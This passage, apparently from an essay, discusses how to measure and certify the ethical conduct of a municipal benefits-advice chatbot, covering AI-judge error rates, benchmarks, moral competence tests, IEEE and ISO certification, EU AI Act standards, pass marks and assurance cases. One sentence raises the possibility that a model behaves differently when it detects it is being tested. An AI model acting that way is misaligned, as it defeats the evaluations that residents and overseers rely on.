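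The generalisation from these 1,000 conversations to all those the team might have written by the same method is weaker than the number 1,000 suggests. The team wrote many versions of each set of circumstances, and if a chatbot that mishandles one version tends to mishandle the others, the versions partly repeat each other. Suppose there are 50 sets with 20 versions each, and the correlation between versions in the same set is 0.2. Statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 208 independent conversations. The 95% confidence interval for a 2% breach rate widens from 1.2%–3.1% to roughly 0.8%–4.9%. To narrow it, the team would need to add new sets of circumstances, because more versions of the existing ones would make little difference.

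Extrapolation is the step from test conversations to residents' real enquiries. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* proposes stating every measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. In those terms, the city wants the rate of unequal advice in next year's enquiries, but the team measured it in conversations that it wrote itself. Real residents send photographs of letters, return three days later with another question, or write half a message in Somali. The chatbot might also behave differently if the underlying model detects that it is being tested. The direct remedy is to mark a sample of real conversations, though that requires a pilot and the residents' consent.

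The last inference is from an estimated rate to a decision. Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't suit the context. Suppose the chatbot gives unequal advice in 2% of conversations. If the council's own telephone staff do so in 4% of calls, rejecting the chatbot would leave residents worse off on this criterion, but if the staff's rate is 0.5%, launching it would leave them worse off. The team can't tell which case applies from its 1,000 conversations, because they contain no information about the staff.

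Doubts also accumulate along the chain of inferences. If the city were 90% sure of each of the four inferences, and its doubts about them were independent, it could be only about 66% sure that all four held.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The first inference, scoring, is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 conversations actually break the criterion. The AI judge has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of real breaches, and a specificity of 97%, so it clears 97% of sound conversations. It therefore flags 16 breaches and misses 4, and it also flags 3% of the 980 sound conversations, or about 29. Nearly two-thirds of the roughly 45 flags the evaluators see are false alarms, because sound conversations so outnumber breaches that even a 3% error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

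Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can correct the total. Let *p* be the true breach rate, *Se* the sensitivity, *Sp* the specificity and *a* the share of conversations that the judge flags. Flags come either from real breaches or from false alarms, so on average

*a* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*a* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Here *a* is 0.0454, so *p* = (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 / 0.77 = 0.02, which is the true rate.

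The correction doesn't show which 16 of the 45 flags are real breaches, and it magnifies chance variation. Even if the evaluators knew both error rates exactly and had drawn the conversations at random, 45 flags in 1,000 would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.3% to 3.6%. With a perfect judge, the interval would have been 1.2% to 3.1%.

Small errors in the specificity matter even more. With the same 45 flags, a specificity of 98% implies a breach rate of 3.2%, and a specificity of 96% implies 0.7%. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to mark about 1,100 sound conversations, which is more than the whole test contains. It would be less work to read the 45 flagged conversations and a random 200 of the 955 that the judge cleared. If they found no breach among the 200, they could be 95% confident that the judge had missed no more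 than about 12.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same errors whoever is asking, which is the assumption most in doubt in a test of equal treatment. Pita reports a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. In ten of the 19 categories, the models' errors varied with who was speaking. For low educational ambition, the bias was large enough to reverse the real relationship. A smaller model trained on the human coders' work showed such bias in only one category, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the result.

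The same thing could happen in the city without changing the total. Say 500 test conversations vary only the enquirer's name and the other 500 use shaky English, and the true breach rate is 2% in both halves. The judge falsely flags 1% of sound conversations in the first half and 5% in the second, perhaps because it rates advice in simpler sentences as worse. It will flag about 13 conversations in the first half and 32 in the second, or 45 altogether. Correcting both halves with the average specificity of 97% widens the gap, giving a breach rate of 4.5% for shaky English and a negative rate for names. The evaluators would then report discrimination against residents with poor English, although the difference came entirely from the judge's errors.

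Rerunning the test wouldn't expose the problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to AI judges, takes reliability to mean that scores are stable over time, and a judge that repeats its mistakes every week meets that standard. The team has to estimate the error rates separately for each group. Pita also recommends splitting the construct into parts, making the model quote the passage that supports each part, and combining the parts by a stated rule. The city's judge would have to quote the entitlement that one answer mentions and the other omits, and a reader could check the quotation in seconds.

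### Ranking systems and certifying them

With the original judge's error rates, the city could still pick the better of two vendors. If vendor A has a true breach rate of 2% and vendor B has 6%, the judge flags 4.5% of A's conversations and 7.6% of B's. Both measured rates are wrong and the gap between them is too small, but the order is right. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo bases an account of AI benchmarks on the difference between a compass, which only has to point the right way, and a certificate, which has to justify trust in the level itself.

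Koyejo connects the two with an older distinction by the philosopher Michael Scriven. Formative evaluation helps people improve something during development, while summative evaluation judges at the end whether it works. In Koyejo's view, researchers who defend benchmarks are usually thinking of formative use and policy experts who attack them of summative use, so both can be right. Koyejo cites interviews with practitioners by Hardy and colleagues that fit this account. All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models. Academics found them suitable for tracking research, but people in product and policy work often found them inadequate for substantive decisions.

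The historical evidence comes from ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the same labelling task. When they ran dozens of existing models on the new pictures, accuracy fell by about 10 to 14 percentage points.

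| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pnasnet_large_tf | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| nasnetalarge | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| resnet152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| densenet161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| alexnet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The models' ranking barely changed. The relationship is close to a straight line, with new accuracy about 1.11 times the old minus 20.2 points. Anyone choosing a model would have done almost equally well with either test. But if a certifier had set a pass mark of 75%, at least the top 30 models would have passed on the old pictures and none on the new ones.

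Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 pictures it accounts for only about one point either way. The newest models fell slightly less than the others, whereas they should have fallen furthest if the cause were years of tuning models to the old pictures. Recht and colleagues conclude that their pictures were a little harder. They could reproduce the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. The level of the scores therefore depended on details of how people had selected the pictures, even though the researchers had tried hard to keep those details the same.

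Koyejo calls this result a proof of possibility and warns against treating it as a law. The order held on a fresh, harder sample of the same task, but it may not hold if some developers train their models for the test and others don't. The judge's errors can also change the order. Suppose vendor B has a true breach rate of 1%, but writes in a plain style that makes the judge falsely flag 8% of its sound conversations. The judge would flag 8.7% of B's conversations against 4.5% of A's, and the city would choose the worse chatbot. A ranking therefore needs its own evidence, though less than a certificate does.

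Mistakes in formative and summative evaluation also affect different people. A developer who misreads a score during development wastes a training run. When a chatbot passes a final test it should have failed, the residents suffer the consequences, though they had no say in the measurement. The city can limit the damage with a pilot, but a regulator often can't try a system out first. It also faces companies that optimise for whatever threshold it writes into the rules.

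Koyejo grants that certificates exist in narrow regulated fields such as medical devices and aviation, but says "we mostly do not yet know how to build" one for open-ended AI systems. In its most careful form, the measurement view is that scores are useful as a guide to improvement, while an ethical certificate is still unfinished work.

### Competence or reliable performance

Some researchers think that even an accurate count of good answers leaves out why the system gave them. In February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a proposal in *Nature* for testing moral competence. Its central distinction is between moral performance and moral competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. A system shows moral performance if it produces morally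 appropriate outputs, and moral competence if it does so because of morally relevant considerations.

Competence is hard to test partly because language models have been trained on the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. A model may produce a good answer by imitating one it was trained on or by predicting what the questioner wants to hear. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial tests, with new questions that a model can't get right by predicting what people expect. One example is a strange family situation created by artificial insemination.

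Moral judgement also depends on many features of a situation. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose questions in which testers can change such features to see whether a model responds to the relevant ones and ignores the rest. Testers should also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short free response instead of a multiple-choice answer.

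Their third challenge is that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. They don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop culturally specific evaluations.

May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It recommends that readers check this by giving one of the best models a moral problem. May doesn't deny that the model would perform well, but a reader who tried a well-known dilemma couldn't tell moral competence from a good imitation of it.

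Part of the disagreement is about definitions. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, tests of moral competence reach different conclusions because they define it differently. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, without mentioning the reasons for acting. If the vendor's software strips out names before they reach the model, the chatbot can follow the principle of ignoring names. That might count as competence on a literal reading of this definition, but it wouldn't for Haas and colleagues, because the model hasn't weighed anything.

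Kilov and colleagues still want tests to assess more than verdicts. They object that existing tests tend to present ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, and rarely check whether a model notices that it needs more information. For example, a resident may not mention that a partner moved out last month, and good advice may depend on the chatbot asking.

A system doesn't need competence to earn an ethical certificate for a narrow, stable task. If the chatbot must state the correct appeal deadline, residents lose nothing when it reads the date from a table without understanding why deadlines matter. Competence matters more when nobody can sample the situations the system will face. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable moral performance at scale. On this argument, it supports Kane's extrapolation step by giving a reason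 to expect good conduct in cases no tester thought of. UAB Reporter gives organ transplant allocation as a case where the question of competence needs an answer first.

But competence is an ability, which a system can have without using. A chatbot might be able to identify exactly why a resident needs to know the deadline, and still leave it out because the vendor has instructed it to discourage appeals. The resident would lose the appeal even though a certificate of the chatbot's competence was accurate. Outsiders also have to infer competence largely from how the system performs on further cases, chosen to distinguish between possible reasons for its answers.

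Certifiers can therefore use the tests without certifying the competence. Requirement Z could state that the chatbot's advice must change whenever a change in circumstances alters what the resident can claim, and stay equally good when only the name or dialect changes. Covering every case would be expensive, because ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations. Testers would have to start with single changes and add the combinations in which benefits experts expect an exception. Even a limited set of these tests would fix a weakness of the city's original test, because a chatbot that gives everyone the same poor advice would now fail.

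## The view that AI systems can be certified against published ethical criteria

Supporters of certification want a competent outsider to check an AI system against a published list of requirements and report the result in a form the public can use. This doesn't require measuring ethics as a whole. Residents who want to ask their city's chatbot about housing support, for example, can't run 1,000 test conversations first, and supporters think they are better off with the certifier's verdict than with the vendor's word.

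### The information gap

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) starts from the familiar economic problem that the seller of an AI system knows far more about it than the buyer. The buyer therefore has trouble choosing a good supplier and, later, checking that the supplier keeps its promises. The gap is especially wide in AI because the systems are opaque and few users have the data or expertise to examine them.

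A resident sees one answer and can't tell whether someone with a different name would have got a better one. Unequal treatment shows up only across many conversations. Cihon and colleagues call qualities like equal treatment credence attributes, and point out that an organised third party can collect the observations that no individual has. Other qualities, such as whether the vendor tested the chatbot in several dialects before launch, can't be observed from outside. Cihon and colleagues call these Potemkin attributes, after the sham villages of Russian legend, and a certifier needs inside information to check them.

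The gap also hurts careful vendors. The city will probably buy the cheaper chatbot if it can't tell which vendor spent months testing for equal treatment and which just wrote a paragraph about it. A certification mark that only careful vendors can earn rewards their work and gives other vendors a reason to catch up.

Most of the evidence that certification improves companies' practices comes from outside AI. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, in which certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices in place, and companies with those practices performed better environmentally. They report similar findings for the ISO 9000 series on quality management. These are correlations, though, and some of the same literature suggests that companies with higher revenues adopt standards more thoroughly because they can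 afford to, so some certified companies might have done well anyway.

A certificate can also fail in two ways that Cihon and colleagues describe. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certifier gets the facts wrong, passing a system that breaches the criteria or refusing one that meets them. To prevent this, they recommend repeated assessment by qualified, independent people who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. In "means-ends decoupling", the system meets the criteria, but the criteria don't achieve their purpose. For example, if requirement Z obliged the vendor to use a particular set of training conversations because it covers many dialects, the vendor would have to keep using it even after someone published a better set.

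Because AI changes quickly, Cihon and colleagues suggest that certification schemes emphasise governance criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and keep updating the technical ones. This makes a scheme easier to maintain, but criteria that still apply after every change of model depend very little on what the model does.

Publishing the criteria also meets LaCroix and Luccioni's demand for a definition and lets outsiders join the argument. The migrants' association can object that a requirement is too weak, and a journalist can object that the chatbot doesn't meet it. How much outsiders can check depends on the requirement. Anyone can open the chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as a machine, but checking whether the vendor keeps a register of ethical complaints requires access to the vendor's files.

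### What IEEE's ethics mark attests

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards, runs CertifAIEd, one of the few certification schemes explicitly about ethics. It assesses products for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

An applicant goes through four phases, which IEEE describes as a collaboration between the applicant's development team and authorised experts. In the enquiry phase, the city's vendor and the experts would agree on the chatbot's ethical scope, complexity and impact. The scope might cover only the chatbot's answers, or also the handover to a council employee when the chatbot can't help. In the ethics profiling phase, the experts would determine how much ethical risk the chatbot poses and which criteria apply. They would then assess it against those criteria and their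 evidence requirements. If it passed, IEEE would issue a certificate and a mark.

IEEE's published specification for transparency, for example, sets the fewest requirements for low-impact systems and more for medium-impact ones. A system likely to harm people's health, safety or welfare has to meet them all. The chatbot might belong in this last group, since someone who misses an appeal deadline can lose their home.

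Even a low-impact system must tell users they are dealing with AI, let them opt out, and let them challenge its decisions effectively. The vendor could do this with a notice in the chat window, an option to speak to a person, and a complaints procedure that works. These protections are useful and an assessor can check them in an afternoon, but they only help residents who suspect that the advice is wrong.

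For other requirements, the vendor can submit organisation charts, user manuals, policy statements, accuracy figures for the AI components, logs of inputs and outcomes, audit reports, and interviews with employees or clients. The logs, accuracy figures and interviews may provide some evidence of how the chatbot behaves. The vendor itself writes much of the rest, and Cihon and colleagues advise assessors not to rely on such documents alone.

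Sometimes the evidence doesn't match the requirement. One mandatory item is "Avoid bias and discrimination in AIS architecture", where AIS stands for autonomous intelligent systems. The nine kinds of evidence for its group of requirements include consent records, an opt-out and the names of major shareholders, but no test for bias. IEEE has separate criteria for algorithmic bias, which may well require such a test. The goal of another group of requirements is "complete confidence in total system behavior". Nobody can have that confidence in a chatbot built on a language model, even with a good manual.

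Assessors decide by looking for critical findings in the mandatory requirements and giving an overall score from 1 to 5. A score of 3, "meets baseline requirements", is usually enough, though particularly risky elements may need a higher score. Assessors use professional judgement to choose between 3 and 2 ("needs improvement"), so the scheme needs evidence that two assessors would make the same choice for the same chatbot.

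IEEE says its mark attests to a system's "conformance to ethical criteria". More exactly, it attests that authorised experts examined one product against the criteria they had selected for it and found the evidence sufficient for its level of risk. Many of these requirements concern design and governance. The mark doesn't include a breach rate, and it doesn't mean that the chatbot gives equally good advice to everyone who asks.

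The criteria are also less public than they should be under the argument for publication. The transparency specification covers only the first of three levels of detail, and it carries a notice that it is not an IEEE standard. IEEE also acknowledges that certification can't cover every eventuality, and that without updates the criteria may no longer match current practice.

Vienna was the first city to earn the mark, and IEEE presents it as an example of how certification can build public trust. But IEEE certifies individual products, and its account of the Vienna case does not name the product it assessed. A resident who hears that Vienna has an AI ethics certificate could easily assume that it covers whichever municipal system they are using.

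Since 2026, IEEE has also offered a lesser logo, "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". A licensed individual assessor carries out what IEEE calls a basic review, which falls short of the requirements for certification. A new lead assessor pays $999 a year for the licence, and the company pays $499 a year for each listing in a public register. Upgrading to full certification costs $2,999, less the listing fee. IEEE says that the logo "proves company dedication to ethical AI", but a basic review is weak evidence for that claim. People may also confuse the two marks because their names are nearly the same.

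### A product, an organisation or a test result

CertifAIEd certifies a product, but a vendor can instead have its AI management system certified against ISO/IEC 42001. This standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting mistakes. Cihon and colleagues found in 2021 that AI certification was neglecting management processes, and the standard fills much of that gap.

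The certificate covers how the vendor manages the chatbot, so it remains accurate even if the vendor ships an update every month, as long as the vendor keeps managing the updates properly. For the same reason, the certificate doesn't establish how the chatbot behaves. An auditor could approve a vendor whose well-run procedure finds unequal advice in 10% of conversations, records the finding, and schedules a correction for next year.

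An organisation's idea of risk may also differ from the public's. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the two differ fundamentally in their objectives and their concept of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. If a system gives bad benefits advice, for example, its vendor may see the risk as losing the contract, although residents could lose their benefits.

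TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, comes closer to certifying a test result. It developed the Trusted AI scheme with a software research centre in Hagenberg and Johannes Kepler University Linz. According to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from the partners' joint venture, the aim is to turn machine-learning research into objective, traceable and reproducible tests. Assessors consider performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development and data protection. They mainly check whether a system demonstrably has the quality it needs in a defined area of application.

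This is better evidence of conduct than an organisation chart, but only within the defined area. If the area is written enquiries in German about housing support, the result doesn't cover a resident who writes in Turkish or asks about an appeal. An overall accuracy rate can also miss errors concentrated in one group. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000 enquiries, 100 of them from people with limited German, and answers 980 correctly. If all 20 errors affect those 100 people, a certificate for 98% accuracy would be correct, although one in five of them got a wrong answer. The press release supports the claim that the partners offer independent testing, but it gives no pass mark or error rates, so it doesn't show how demanding the tests are.

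The city could reasonably ask a vendor for all three kinds of certificate. It would then know that the product has certain safeguards, that the vendor has procedures for dealing with problems, and that the chatbot met a given standard on a particular test. It would still have to check whether that test covered equal treatment.

### The route through the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system classed as high-risk must meet published requirements before it can be sold. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and biometric identification. An AI system can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the main obligations to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, partly because the technical standards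 weren't ready.

Annex III also includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. The city's chatbot would probably count if it evaluated residents' claims for the council, though perhaps not if it only explained the rules. Under the 2024 Act, the vendor of such a chatbot carries out its own conformity assessment, a procedure called internal control. The vendor checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary this is a first-party declaration, not certification.

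Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national authority to carry out assessments. Even for these systems, the 2024 Act lets a vendor choose internal control if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. For AI in Annex I products, the assessment follows the law that covers the product. The 2026 amendments make clear that a high-risk AI component doesn't automatically oblige the maker to use a notified body if that law also allows the maker to rely on standards.

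The standards therefore cover much of what people might expect an outside assessor to decide. The European Commission asks standards bodies to write them, reviews the results, and publishes in the EU's Official Journal a reference to each one it accepts. If a vendor follows such a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"), so the vendor doesn't have to prove separately that the standard is a good interpretation of the law.

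So far the EU's AI Act has only one harmonised standard. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an engineering news report from Ingenieros.es. The standard covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but the presumption does not extend to whether its data are free of harmful bias or its chatbot is accurate.

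The standard most directly relevant to equal treatment, prEN 18283 on managing bias, is still a draft, as the prefix "pr" indicates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that all the other requested standards were still under development. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A vendor can follow the draft on bias now and may learn from it, but doing so creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the language model underneath the chatbot, by October.

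The 2024 Act's four-year and five-year limits on certificates matter less than they appear to, because they apply only to certificates from notified bodies. A vendor under internal control has no certificate to expire. In either case, the vendor needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the vendor replaced the language model and the chatbot began to treat dialects differently, the system would need a new assessment. Whether a monthly update counts is less obvious, and the vendor is usually the first to judge. If the vendor planned and documented a change in the original assessment, it can make that change without a new assessment.

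The rules for older systems also depend on whether the design changes. If a company lawfully puts a recruitment tool on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after the December deadline without additional certification. If it changes the design significantly, the full obligations apply. This spares companies from reassessing everything at once, but it also gives them a reason not to change old designs, even ones they could make fairer.

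### Who settles the ethical questions

If standards give "bias" or "acceptable risk" a practical meaning, the people who write them are making ethical decisions. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. In September 2025, a complaint about this committee from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory led to an official inquiry. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho observes that the standards bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, as well as technical ones.

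The complainant objected that the public can't see who sits on the committee, which interests they represent or what they say in meetings, and alleged that big technology companies dominate it. The committee's code of conduct makes this hard to check. Under the code, participants may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings that isn't in the official minutes, and those minutes are not public.

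In its reply to the inquiry, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It will check each finished standard against the Act before citing it. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it. The Commission also argued that industry has to be heavily involved, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

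The Commission responded to the charge of corporate dominance by citing a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against the charge, because the Commission holds no official statistics on participation and the experts' membership list omits their professional affiliations. An "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients, so the complainant wants consultants to name their clients. A headcount also doesn't measure who has the time to attend every meeting and draft the text. The EU funds consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business groups to take part in standardisation. The consumer body ANEC, for example, receives about €1.37 million a year on average, though this has to cover standards of every kind.

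The Commission's review is a safeguard against a standard that contradicts the Act, but a weaker one where the Act leaves a choice open. Once a standard satisfies the legal and procedural requirements, the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content. Under its checklist, standards should also be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and their tests should be reproducible. That is sensible for the companies that have to follow the standards, but someone has to make those choices first. A bias standard that specified one measure of fairness would settle, for its users, the kind of dispute that arose over the COMPAS crime-risk tool. Letting each company choose its own measure would also be an ethical decision.

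The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European Ombudsman notes that the Court didn't decide whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission holds that drafts and supporting documents are not yet law, and that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 27 November 2026, more than a year after opening an inquiry, Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

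The objection weakens the claim that publication opens the meaning of "ethical" to challenge. By the time the migrants' association can read a draft, the committee may have spent two years discarding alternatives the association would have preferred. Minutes would at least let the association see what those alternatives were and why the committee rejected them. The objection doesn't defeat the case for certification, though, because criteria from a partly closed committee are still easier to challenge than a vendor's private idea of ethics.

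### How a pass mark turns a score into a decision

Every certifier must eventually grant or refuse certification. Suppose body X tests the city's chatbot on 1,000 new conversations and certifies it if at most 20 breach the criterion. X intends to pass chatbots with a true breach rate of 2% or less. But the number of breaches in the test varies by chance, so a chatbot with a true rate slightly above 2% will sometimes pass, and one with a rate slightly below 2% will sometimes fail.

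If the conversations are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, the number of breaches follows a binomial distribution. For a true breach rate *p*, the chance of passing is the sum, over every *k* from 0 to 20, of the probability of exactly *k* breaches:

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(1000 − *k*).

The last column of the table gives the chance that an unchanged chatbot passes at least once in five attempts, each with new conversations.

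| True breach rate | Passes on one attempt | Passes at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1.5% | 92% | over 99% |
| 2.0% | 56% | 98% |
| 2.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 3.0% | 3% | 16% |

A chatbot with a true breach rate of 2.5% should fail, but passes about 18% of the time. One with a rate of 1.5% should pass, but fails about 8% of the time. X can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. To keep the chance of certifying a chatbot with a 2% breach rate below 5%, X would have to allow no more than 12 breaches, and the 1.5% chatbot would then fail about 73% of the time. The right balance depends on how much worse it is to expose residents to bad advice than to turn away a decent vendor. X should publish that ethical judgement along with the limit.

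A larger test reduces both kinds of mistake. With 10,000 independent conversations and a limit of 200 breaches, the 2.5% chatbot would pass less than once in a thousand attempts, and the 1.5% chatbot would almost never fail. But the conversations have to be independent. If X used 50 sets of circumstances with 20 similar versions of each, as in the earlier example, the 2.5% chatbot's chance of passing the original test would rise from 18% to more than a third.

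The judge's mistakes can affect the result even more than chance does. If X applied its limit of 20 to the flags of an AI judge with a 3% false-alarm rate, a chatbot with no breaches would fail about 97% of the time. X therefore has to count only confirmed breaches or correct for the judge's errors before applying the limit.

Retesting is the easiest way to get around a pass mark without breaking any rule. The 2.5% chatbot has a 0.82 chance of failing each test, so its chance of failing five in a row is 0.82⁵, or about 0.37. A vendor willing to wait and pay the fees therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one pass. Retesting does no harm when the requirement is a safeguard, because a vendor that adds a missing button for reaching a human has fixed the problem. When the requirement is a breach rate, a vendor can pass a retest by luck without having changed anything.

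X could prevent this by counting all attempts on the same version together. Five attempts would then count as one test of 5,000 conversations with a limit of 100 breaches, and the 2.5% chatbot's chance of passing would fall to about 1%. A vendor that had improved its chatbot could start a new count, but X would need to verify that more than the version number had changed. X would also need to know about attempts with other certifiers, since a vendor that had failed four times elsewhere could otherwise present its fifth attempt as its first.

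## The view that a limited, argued claim should replace the certificate

A resident who sees body X's mark learns that the chatbot passed, but not how many conversations X tested, how similar they were, or how often the vendor had failed before. Some engineers and ethicists would replace the mark with a published argument. The vendor or the city would make a limited claim about the chatbot, give the reasons for believing it, and state in advance what would make them withdraw it. Critics could then dispute a particular step in the argument.

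### How an assurance case works

Safety engineers call this kind of document an assurance case. Britain's offshore industry adopted assurance cases about safety, known as safety cases, after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) reports that such cases now often inform the approval of new systems in defence, aviation and healthcare.

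An assurance case starts from a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) gives the example of a knock at the door, which is good evidence that a friend has arrived only if the friend is expected around that time. A written case has to state that assumption. A defeater is a fact that would undermine the claim or a step towards it, such as a text message from the friend about a delayed train.

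Burr and Leslie extend the method from safety to ethical goals. Their main example is a hospital tool that sorts incoming patients by how likely they are to get worse. They consider the claim "this tool is fair" too vague because it doesn't specify which idea of fairness the team means. The team has to name the system, the setting and a defined goal, such as greater health equity. It then lists what must be true of the tool and the project to meet that goal, and attaches evidence to each item. If the team adjusted the tool to satisfy a particular measure of fairness, the team also has to explain why that measure suits the hospital. One acceptable reason is that a representative group of patients and experts chose it after discussion.

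The team starts the case while planning the project and keeps revising it once the tool is in use. Starting early may help people notice, before they collect the data, that it would leave out a group of patients. But many of the supporting claims in the example are about how people ran the project. A panel's check of the data for bias, for instance, is weak evidence that the tool treats patients fairly.

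Porter and colleagues propose a more ambitious template, in which the main claim is that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting is ethically acceptable. They define this to mean that nobody affected "could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". An objection defeats the claim only if it is reasonable, and they explain what counts as reasonable using the social contract tradition in philosophy. A reasonable objector seeks an arrangement that others with the same attitude could also accept, rather than just an advantage.

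Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robo-taxi service. The team lists the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each affected group, then asks whether the distribution is fair. Nobody should bear risks without any benefit, so pedestrians have to gain something from the service, and taxi drivers who may lose their jobs need compensation. The team also checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example by being hard for disabled passengers to use. Finally, representatives of the affected groups and experts adjust the plan until no group has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to take part so that the most powerful participants don't just get their way.

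This would raise questions that the city couldn't answer with any set of test conversations. If the council closed its advice desk because the chatbot was cheaper, residents who can't write in English would lose a service and get nothing in return, however well the chatbot scored.

The template's first real case study concerned Dora, an automated system that phones patients in place of a clinician, for instance after cataract surgery. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, report that in an earlier study Dora had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86% against an eye specialist's decisions. They then worked through the template in four workshops and found an unexpected risk to the autonomy of frontline clinicians, which accuracy figures alone wouldn't have revealed. However, the findings were interim, three of the six authors worked for Dora's developer, and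 the team was still planning workshops with a wider range of people. The study is reasonable evidence that the method helps a team notice neglected problems, but much weaker evidence that the resulting verdict would be right.

### A short case for the city's chatbot

The city could use the same method for a narrower claim. Suppose its team has these materials:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Until the benefit rules change in April, version Y gives worse advice because of the enquirer's name, dialect or shaky English in at most 7% of written English enquiries about housing support. "Worse" means a missed entitlement, a wrong deadline, a wrong form or being turned away. |
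| Argument | The test resembles residents' enquiries, the marking is accurate enough, and residents use the version that the team tested. The test result is therefore a fair guide to the advice they get. |
| Evidence from evaluation | The AI judge flagged 20 breaches in 1,000 test conversations. |
| Evidence from validation | Two welfare advisers confirmed all 20 breaches and found none in a random 200 of the 980 conversations that the judge had cleared. The mix of topics matches last year's housing enquiries. |
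| Assumptions | The chatbot behaves with residents as it did in the test. The signs in the test are typical of those in real messages. |
| Defeaters | The vendor replaces the language model, or a monthly check of 100 real conversations finds 12 or more breaches. |

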